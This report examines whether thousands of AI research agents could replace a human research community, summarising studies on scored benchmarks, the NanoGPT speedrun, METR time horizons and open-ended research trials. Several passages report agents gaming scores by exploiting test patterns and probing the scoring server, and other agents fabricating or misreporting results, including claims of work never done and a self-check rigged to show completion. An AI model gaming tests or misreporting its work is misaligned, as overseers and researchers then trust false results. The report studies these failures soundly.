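# Can thousands of AI research agents replace a human research community?

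## What would it mean for AI agents to replace a research community?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly experimental. A researcher changes something in the way a system learns, trains it again and measures whether it has improved. AI systems can now do much of this work themselves. They can propose a change, write code to test it, run the test and report the result. Because software is easy to copy, a company with one such system can quickly start a thousand copies if it has enough computers. It is much less clear whether those copies could replace a research field, in which results build on one another over years. The answer depends on what "replace" means.

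### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training run sets. During training, the program predicts the next word of an example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats across an enormous body of text. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months. A fine-tuning run, which adapts a finished model to one task, can take an hour or two.

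A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output returns to the model as text so it can write the next command. With a code editor and permission to start training runs, an agent can carry an experiment from idea to result. Both the agent and the training runs it starts use computing power. Experiment compute is the portion used for experiments, and a laboratory can run short of it even when it has plenty of agents.

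Researchers use a held-out test to find out whether a method works. The test is a set of examples that they keep out of training. A model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers use new examples to check whether it has learned anything general.

### One agent, one day, one experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of nine research agents at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main version, a small model reads pairs of chatbot replies and labels the better one, often wrongly. A model about eight times its size then learns from those labels and has to end up better than its teacher.

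The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the strong model, the student, reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

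An agent might start its day in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a loosely worded research direction, some working code for older methods, and a forum where the other agents post their findings. Nobody prescribes its steps. It might take up an idea that these agents did develop, which is that the teacher is more confident in some labels than others, so perhaps the student should learn from those first. To save compute, the agent tries this on a slice of the data. If the trial looks promising, it trains the student for two passes over the half of the examples that the teacher labeled most confidently, then for three passes over all of them with smaller adjustments. Each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.

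The agent then has the student label the held-out examples and sends the labels to a remote server, which holds the correct labels and returns a score. If the score is poor, the agent can read the training logs to check whether the problem was the idea or a setting, and run the experiment again. Finally, it posts its findings and uploads its code for the other agents.

The nine agents worked about 800 hours in total over five days, or some 18 hours a day each, at roughly $22 an hour, so one agent's day cost about $400. An agent could do several training runs in a day, but a proper experiment needs several runs to test the new method, compare it with the old one, and repeat the results to rule out luck. One finished experiment per agent per day is a reasonable rough estimate for models this small.

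### Where the claim comes from

Wen and colleagues wrote that thousands of such agents in parallel could, in principle, "compress months of human research into hours". They were extrapolating from nine agents, which beat the methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning, and they were writing about problems with a score. They wanted to hand over well-specified work so that people could spend their time on vaguer and riskier questions. This report examines the larger claim that thousands of agents, each with enough compute for one experiment a day, could match the cumulative work of a research field.

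Research has serial depth, meaning that some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding agents does not shorten that wait. If 800 hours of work were split evenly among 1,000 agents working at the same time, each would get 48 minutes, which may not be enough for a single fine-tuning run. No agent would see a result in time to try something better, and none could learn from another's failure.

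The idea predates these experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking 30 times faster than a person. This would multiply mental labour by 900. The main expectation from the interviews was that compute for experiments would then limit progress.

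### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to build, by September 2026, a system with the abilities of a research intern and, by March 2028, a fully autonomous AI researcher that can run its own projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Pachocki later spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, working in tandem with its own researchers.

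On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It kept the 2028 date for the full researcher and reported strong progress. Kahn (2026) explained in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the full researcher would differ from the intern by setting its own questions and needing less supervision.

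In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours they finished 35%, up from 13%. These numbers come from OpenAI's November update, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The figures do not contradict the declaration, because an agent that fails on most tasks the length of a working day can still finish some that take several days. But they do suggest that "can carry out" means the agents sometimes succeed. As of August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

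### What a community does besides run experiments

The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI uses these phases to sort its agents' work. A single team goes through all six, but a research community also does several things that no one team can do alone.

A research community chooses questions through many separate decisions by funders, laboratories and individuals. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, argue that dividing the decisions this way is useful because the knowledge needed to assign research well is also scattered, and largely unknown. They have built a population of some ten thousand agents on that principle. No one assigns research topics. Laboratories within the population compete for computing power by writing proposals, which a panel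 of AI judges ranks.

A community also checks results. Reviewers read them, other groups repeat them, and rivals have a strong incentive to look for flaws. The system that Asaria and colleagues built includes "skeptic" agents, whose proposals to replicate or refute earlier results compete for the same funds. These agents never exchange messages with the agents they check. Results that survive checking then have to reach other groups. Papers, shared code and conferences let one group use another's finding in its own method, often for a purpose that the group that made the finding never considered.

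Standards are less visible. A field has to agree on what counts as a fair comparison, and an experiment cannot settle that by itself. The agent laboratories faced this problem when they studied whether growing a large model from a smaller, already trained one saves computing power. One laboratory reported that the same kind of result led to two different conclusions, depending on how it counted computing power. Somebody had to ask whether the total should include training the small model.

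Finally, a community trains newcomers. This takes years for people but seems to take almost no time or effort for agents, because a copy starts with everything the original had, including its faults. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* notes that agents can be copied or replaced, and that they can "reproduce shared systematic errors". A student from another department brings different habits and sometimes notices a mistake that everyone else in the group has been making.

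Automation has gone furthest in running experiments. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, rates its developers' own use of AI on a four-level scale. Experimentation and monitoring are at the top level, where AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms is two levels lower, where AI executes workflows that people have specified. This is one team's assessment of itself, though it fits the small share of planning in OpenAI's data.

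### Three meanings of "substitute"

In the most modest sense, agents replace a research community if they answer the questions people set as well as human researchers would. Experimenters can test this directly by giving both the same problem and comparing the answers. The comparison is cleanest when an automatic test can grade them. OpenAI's intern is an attempt to match human researchers on well-defined tasks.

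Equal progress requires much more. Agents would have to advance a whole field as fast as its people do, year after year, which includes finding the next questions and rejecting wrong answers. Nobody can test that in a week, so the evidence is indirect. Companies measure their own pace, but their people and agents work together, which makes the contributions hard to separate. Economists model what additional researchers add. A few trials have used large populations of agents, but this work is at an early stage. Asaria and colleagues, for example, have not yet compared their organised society with an unorganised swarm on the same computing budget.

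In a research field with no people, AI agents would set the aims, judge the work and keep the field going by themselves. There is almost no evidence about such a field. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. But according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the company also reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured. Even the society of ten thousand agents has a human "mayor", who writes the calls for proposals and controls the budget.

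Few of the people building these systems say they want a field without people. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything "is not the future we want", and the central argument of *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) depends on human authority over research priorities and acceptable risks. So OpenAI's planned researcher, which would choose its own questions, suggests a goal of matching the progress of a human research community with people still in charge.

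### Why a count of experiments is not a measure of progress

A thousand agents that each finish one experiment a day would complete 365,000 in a year. At $400 per agent per day, they would cost about $146 million, and that price is for experiments on very small models.

Some of those experiments would succeed by luck. If none of the year's ideas worked, but each had a one in twenty chance of looking good on its test, the agents would still report 18,250 discoveries. Other experiments would be repeats under another name. Some of the agents that Wen and colleagues ran trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. A simple tally would count every attempt as an experiment.

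Even sound experiments speed up only the experimental part of research. If coding and testing take 80% of a project's time and agents cut that to nothing, the project finishes five times sooner, and adding another million agents would not make it any faster. OpenAI expects a similar pattern, in which the tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' effort as automation proceeds and become the bottleneck. The company recorded its highest number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but it also had much more computing power than before, and it warns that such counts are easy to collect and hard to interpret. By then its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but nobody has shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science, as eWeek noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

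People then have to read what the agents produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), two or more groups of agents worked on theoretical topics for a few weeks and produced notes, drafts, proofs and code that the people in charge expected to take months to review. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that computation can run in parallel while people have to judge one thing at a time. At ten minutes each, 365,000 reports would take one person about 30 working years to read.

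## What do agents achieve when the result can be scored?

Research agents have their best record on scored problems, where an automatic test grades the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen tests and demonstrations of this kind. In some, an agent reproduces a published study from its code and data. In others, it enters data-science contests from the website Kaggle or has a fixed time to improve a small language model's scores on question-answering tests. A program can grade any number of attempts by the same rule for very little money. But someone first has to find a number that measures what they want, which rules out a good deal of research.

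### The basic loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released a research agent called autoresearch. The program is only 630 lines long, according to VentureBeat. It gives an agent the script that trains a small language model, and the agent repeats these steps:

1. Read the current training script.
2. Propose a change, such as more layers or a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).
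3. Edit the script.
4. Train the model, typically for five minutes on one chip.
5. Score the trained model on held-out text.
6. If the score beats the best so far, keep the change. If not, restore the previous script.
7. Return to step 1.

The agent accepts every change that improves the score and rejects every change that worsens it, a method computer scientists call greedy hill climbing. It can therefore get stuck on a solution that no single change improves, even when a better one is only a few changes away.

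The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to store each byte of new text, so a lower score means better prediction. In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a reduction of 2.8%. One user of the project asked whether anybody would notice such a small difference. Karpathy replied that the gains were real because the agent was getting more performance out of the same computing power.

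In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 whose improvements added up and also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had thought the project was already well tuned. Only about 3% of the changes succeeded, which is acceptable when a failed experiment takes five minutes but would be a serious problem in research where each experiment takes weeks.

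Another user worried that so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, the held-out text used to decide which changes to keep. The agent never trains on that text, but it uses it hundreds of times to choose between changes. With 700 attempts, a few useless changes could get into the script by luck. It is some reassurance that the improvements carried over to larger models. A cleaner check is to measure the final result once on a test set, a second set of examples that plays no part in the search.

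### Does a more elaborate search do better?

Greedy search misses pairs of changes that help together but do harm separately, because it tests each change alone and rejects it. Many research agents therefore work on several versions of the code at once. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the added complexity is worthwhile. They ran six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks from areas such as fairness, privacy and continual learning, in which a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. In each task, the agent started from an established method and had to improve on it.

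All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, with the same code editor and the same software for running experiments. They differed only in how they chose what to try next:

- Autoresearch climbs greedily.
- The AI Scientist v1 writes a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each one separately.
- The AI Scientist v2, AIDE and AIRA build trees of code versions and decide which branch to extend.
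- OpenEvolve keeps populations of programs and mutates the promising ones.

Every agent had 100 experiments per task and three attempts at each task, for a total of 324 runs. During the search, the agents saw only validation scores. Afterwards, the software graded each run's best version once on a hidden test set. Zou and colleagues measured success as the improvement over the starting method divided by the distance between the worst and best possible scores, and counted any decline as zero. An agent that raised accuracy from 60% to 79% would earn 0.19.

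Autoresearch, a very simple loop, averaged 0.192, nearly matching the 0.193 of The AI Scientist v2, the best of the elaborate systems, at least in 100 steps. The other four were well behind. AIRA, whose tree search has the most theory behind it, ranked at the bottom with The AI Scientist v1.

Despite the near-tie, greedy search did well on tasks where many small edits to the code brought some gain and stalled on tasks where most edits brought none. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent that starts greedily and switches to several branches when it stops improving. It beat the other six. Because the researchers designed it after seeing how the others behaved, they treat the result as preliminary support for their explanation.

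Runs that improved early and kept moving in a consistent direction away from the starting code tended to finish higher. An agent's final score had no significant association with the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried, the amount of text it generated or the hours it took. These are correlations from one model, working on tasks small enough for a single chip to finish an experiment in 40 minutes, but they give some reason to doubt that results rise with spending.

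### Training a strong model from a weak one

Improving an existing method is a fairly modest kind of research. The nine agents that Wen and colleagues ran at Anthropic worked on the open problem of training a strong model with a weaker teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the teacher's score and the best score the student could reach. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, the researchers' student would score 64.6% and the agents' student 79.4%, almost what it would score if trained on correct labels. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including the experiments and the fees for running the agents.

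The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The people were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Even allowing generously for these advantages, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large.

In early trials, Wen and colleagues found that agents performed worse when made to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and full training. Without a prescribed workflow, an agent would often run a small test of an assumption first and start full training only if the assumption held. The agents did benefit from starting in different broad directions, which kept them from all pursuing the same few ideas.

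One of their methods, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, treats the weak teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. Before any training, it asks the strong model which of two chatbot replies is better, repeating the question in several wordings and with the replies in both orders to see how stable the answer is. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, and combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's answers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

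Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher picks reply B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the chance that A is better becomes

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

and A is still the favourite. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives A only 21%. The student trains on these revised probabilities instead of the teacher's raw labels. After training, its predictions help to correct the labels again, and the method goes through this cycle twice.

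### Do the discoveries carry over?

The agents had developed their methods on chatbot replies. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on two other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer code, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

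Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on a far larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-letter answer and did not let the model reason first. They may be right, but this single trial produced no usable improvement.

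This matters for the plan to give thousands of agents an experiment a day, because those experiments use small models to keep costs down, and the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which they developed them. Wen and colleagues also warn that some approaches that failed on their small models might have worked on more capable ones. Agents limited to experiments on small models would discard those approaches.

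The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the test material that had nothing to do with the problem, and others used the scoring system to learn about the answers. The researchers had already removed the shortcuts they could think of, and when they blocked the new ones, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed as few as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

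Their remedy is to test each discovered method on entirely new datasets that the agents have never been able to probe. Harder questions of the same type are not enough, because some of the shortcuts also worked on those. The best method did well by this standard. The agents developed it on chat data, and it also succeeded on mathematics and code, which a trick specific to the chat data could not have done.

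In a later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Success on ten problems is harder to attribute to one lucky choice of dataset, and 28 people are a much better sample of human ability than the earlier study's two. However, the study covered only "well-characterized" failures, which people had already identified and worked out how to measure.

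### A contest against a community

In these studies, the human competitors were individuals or small groups recruited by the experimenters. The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to a research community. It is a public contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as efficiently as possible. Contestants publish their code, and others build on it.

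In one version of the contest, the model, the data and the target error are fixed. Contestants may change the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its measured errors, and related settings such as the learning rate. Whoever reaches the target error in the fewest training steps wins.

For two weeks in spring 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect ran two coding agents on this contest, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

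The staff intervened in the agents' work about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules, restart an agent or move it off a method it had pursued for too long. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions not to, and lost about 22 hours this way in the first session. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

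The agents also depended on other contestants' work. Both could read public submissions, and they were good at combining and tuning the ideas in them. In one session the staff required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Opus found one ingredient of its record, a variant of the standard optimiser, only because a restart led it to fetch recent submissions. After the human record moved ahead of both agents, they retook the lead in a session that used the newer human methods.

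Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how the company repeated the exercise in August 2026 without internet access. It tested 18 models in 153 runs. Each run used eight high-end chips, and some lasted more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points and beat the target on average by a set margin. A recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

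| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Human record (claimed) | 2,600 | 100% | |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to rank them. Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps is much less likely to be chance. Fable 5 had more time, but it and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal hours, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text. *FML-bench* had held the model constant and found that a simple search could match a complicated one, but in this contest the choice of model made a large difference.

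The models mostly found the same ideas, but the better models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments before deciding, and after each change to the recipe they checked whether the older parts still helped. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together, which a greedy loop would have discarded because it keeps only changes that help on their own.

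No run produced a fundamentally new method. Every winning technique resembled something already in the literature, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the contest discourages novelty or the models can't produce it. GPT-5.5's results suggest that the agents benefit from other people's work. It got down to 2,950 steps in the spring, when it could read the community's submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could not. The August run was also far shorter, so the comparison is rough.

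Meanwhile the community improved its best result from 2,990 steps in May to a claimed 2,600 in August. Some contestants probably had help from AI, since four of the contest's official records between late 2025 and early 2026 credited an agent together with a human. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged the agents' contributions up to then "relatively shallow". METR later compared the cost of agents and humans on a version of the contest, but that study also had the agents working alone. METR pointed out this limitation, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported, because in practice researchers mostly use AI as a tool.

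### How long a task can agents finish?

Steps saved in a training contest are hard to compare with answers to any other problem. METR compares different tasks by measuring their difficulty in human working time. Skilled people attempt a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. If nobody completes a task, METR estimates the time. AI agents then attempt the same tasks.

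As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the analysts fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the agent's time horizon. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, the agent would finish a three-hour task 90% of the time and a 54-hour task 33% of the time.

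The longest time horizon for public models in METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, is 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is faster than METR (2026) estimated in January, when it put the doubling time at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

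The January collection already had few tasks left that the best models failed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 27 hours could actually be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

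Equal proportional increases in human time do not always add equal difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Difficulty rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relation was close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the finding matters more for interpreting the early part of the trend than for the latest models.

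An agent at its time horizon still fails half the time. This matters less on a scored problem, because the test picks out the successes and nobody has to look at the rest. If attempts were independent, five agents that each had an even chance would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Copies of one model share many weaknesses, so the real gain would be smaller. This is still the simplest argument for running many agents at once, but it holds only where there is a reliable test.

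Some of METR's tasks are optimisation tasks, which have no pass mark. The person or agent improves a number, such as the speed of a program, and is scored on how far they get. Kinniment and colleagues found that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on Mythos 5.2's performance in a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary of that evaluation.

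METR's human times come from individuals working separately. A community is harder to beat because its members can build on each other's work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, each contestant can start from the best recipe published so far. In August the best agent, without access to that shared work, got most of the way to the community's record but finished 126 steps short.

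## How do agents do on open-ended research questions?

Karpathy's agent had to lower bits per byte, the speedrun contestants had to reduce training steps, and the nine agents at Anthropic had to close a gap. In each case people had already decided what to measure, and that settled much of the research. An agent with a number to improve doesn't have to decide whether the number matters, what evidence would answer the question, or when to abandon an approach and start again.

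One open-ended question is whether a language model's personality divides into separate traits. Before anyone can score an answer, a researcher has to decide what counts as a trait, which traits to study, how to measure them, and what result would mean that the answer is no. Two good researchers could choose differently, and no program can determine which of them chose better, so somebody has to read the work and judge it.

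Anonymous conference reviewers usually judge agents' open-ended research, and their decisions are unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

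### Shadow evaluations

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute posed the question about personality, which was whether researchers can break a model's behaviour down into traits, measure them, and adjust them by changing the model's parameters. A team at the University of Toronto posed the other question, about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect the loss of accuracy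 without knowing the right answers and stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for rented chips, web access, and an initial deadline of five days. The agents could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft, but they gave no advice on the research.

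The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Both graders also found the agents' starting hypotheses reasonable and close to those the graders themselves had tried first.

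The papers were still bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 ("reject") and the alarm paper a 1 ("strong reject"). David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre". The agent had picked its five main traits by hand, used little training data without saying why, and measured the traits in a way that might have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected most to its main conclusion. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent did build an alarm that used only the model's predictions, and it beat two existing detectors on artificial data. On real data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5.

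The logs give a good idea of where the research stalled. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

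The agents' own review subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected unread.

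Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers look better. The agents dropped their attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. The graders were interested in one minor finding, that training a model on the style of misaligned replies, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly.

Two papers are a very small sample. If an agent had a 30% chance of earning at least a "weak accept", which was the median guess in the survey, both papers would still be rejected about half the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The project's core team also discloses that some of its members are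 known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

The logs are stronger evidence than the grades, because the same mistakes turned up in every run. The team repeated the alarm question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did improve by finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small to support a conclusion, and it contributed nothing new.

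### Research to a scientist's specification

Having experts grade every paper is slow, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked experts for their standards in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed one or more follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had published, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The resulting 15 problems are in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning, and an agent can work on all of them with code alone. About half have no single number to improve. In one of these, the agent has to devise an experiment to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

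Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's direction and the full list of conditions. It had web access and no time limit, and the organisers restarted it up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete.

A submission had to pass on integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Completeness means that all the required files are present, and sufficiency means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. Integrity means that a reader can trust the paper, whatever it reports. The integrity checklist for each problem includes whether every number in the paper traces back to the logs, whether the code does what the paper describes, and whether the agent avoided using held-out data during development. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, inspected each submission four times,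 and an item passed if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable.

None of the 135 submissions met every requirement, and 114 failed the integrity check. The paper and the code did not match in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and the agent falsely claimed to have done work in 68, with some submissions counted in more than one group.

| Model | Papers passing every integrity item (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
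|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than the rest on integrity. It passed 98% of the individual items, and none of its papers reported numbers that contradicted the records. It also wrote the only submission that was both trustworthy and complete, though that submission did not meet the scientist's conditions for success.

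GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions. It ranked the groups of agents from different developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. This gives the ranking some support, but the figure of 114 failures depends a good deal on which model is judging.

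Many of the failures also looked more like carelessness than fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one the paper named. This may explain why Opus 4.8 looked honest in the shadow evaluations but failed the integrity check here on all 15 papers. None of the 15 papers matched its code, but the judge never caught the model hard-coding a result and presenting it as computed. Carelessness is still a serious problem for a research community, because the next group will build on the wrong number.

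Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was not critical enough of its own work. For example, Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two sizes, but its script for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then copied the list of experiments from that script into a second one meant to check that everything had run, so the check showed 41 of 41 experiments complete even though four planned ones were missing. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had. Among runs by the same agent, the time spent was not associated with how well the agent did.

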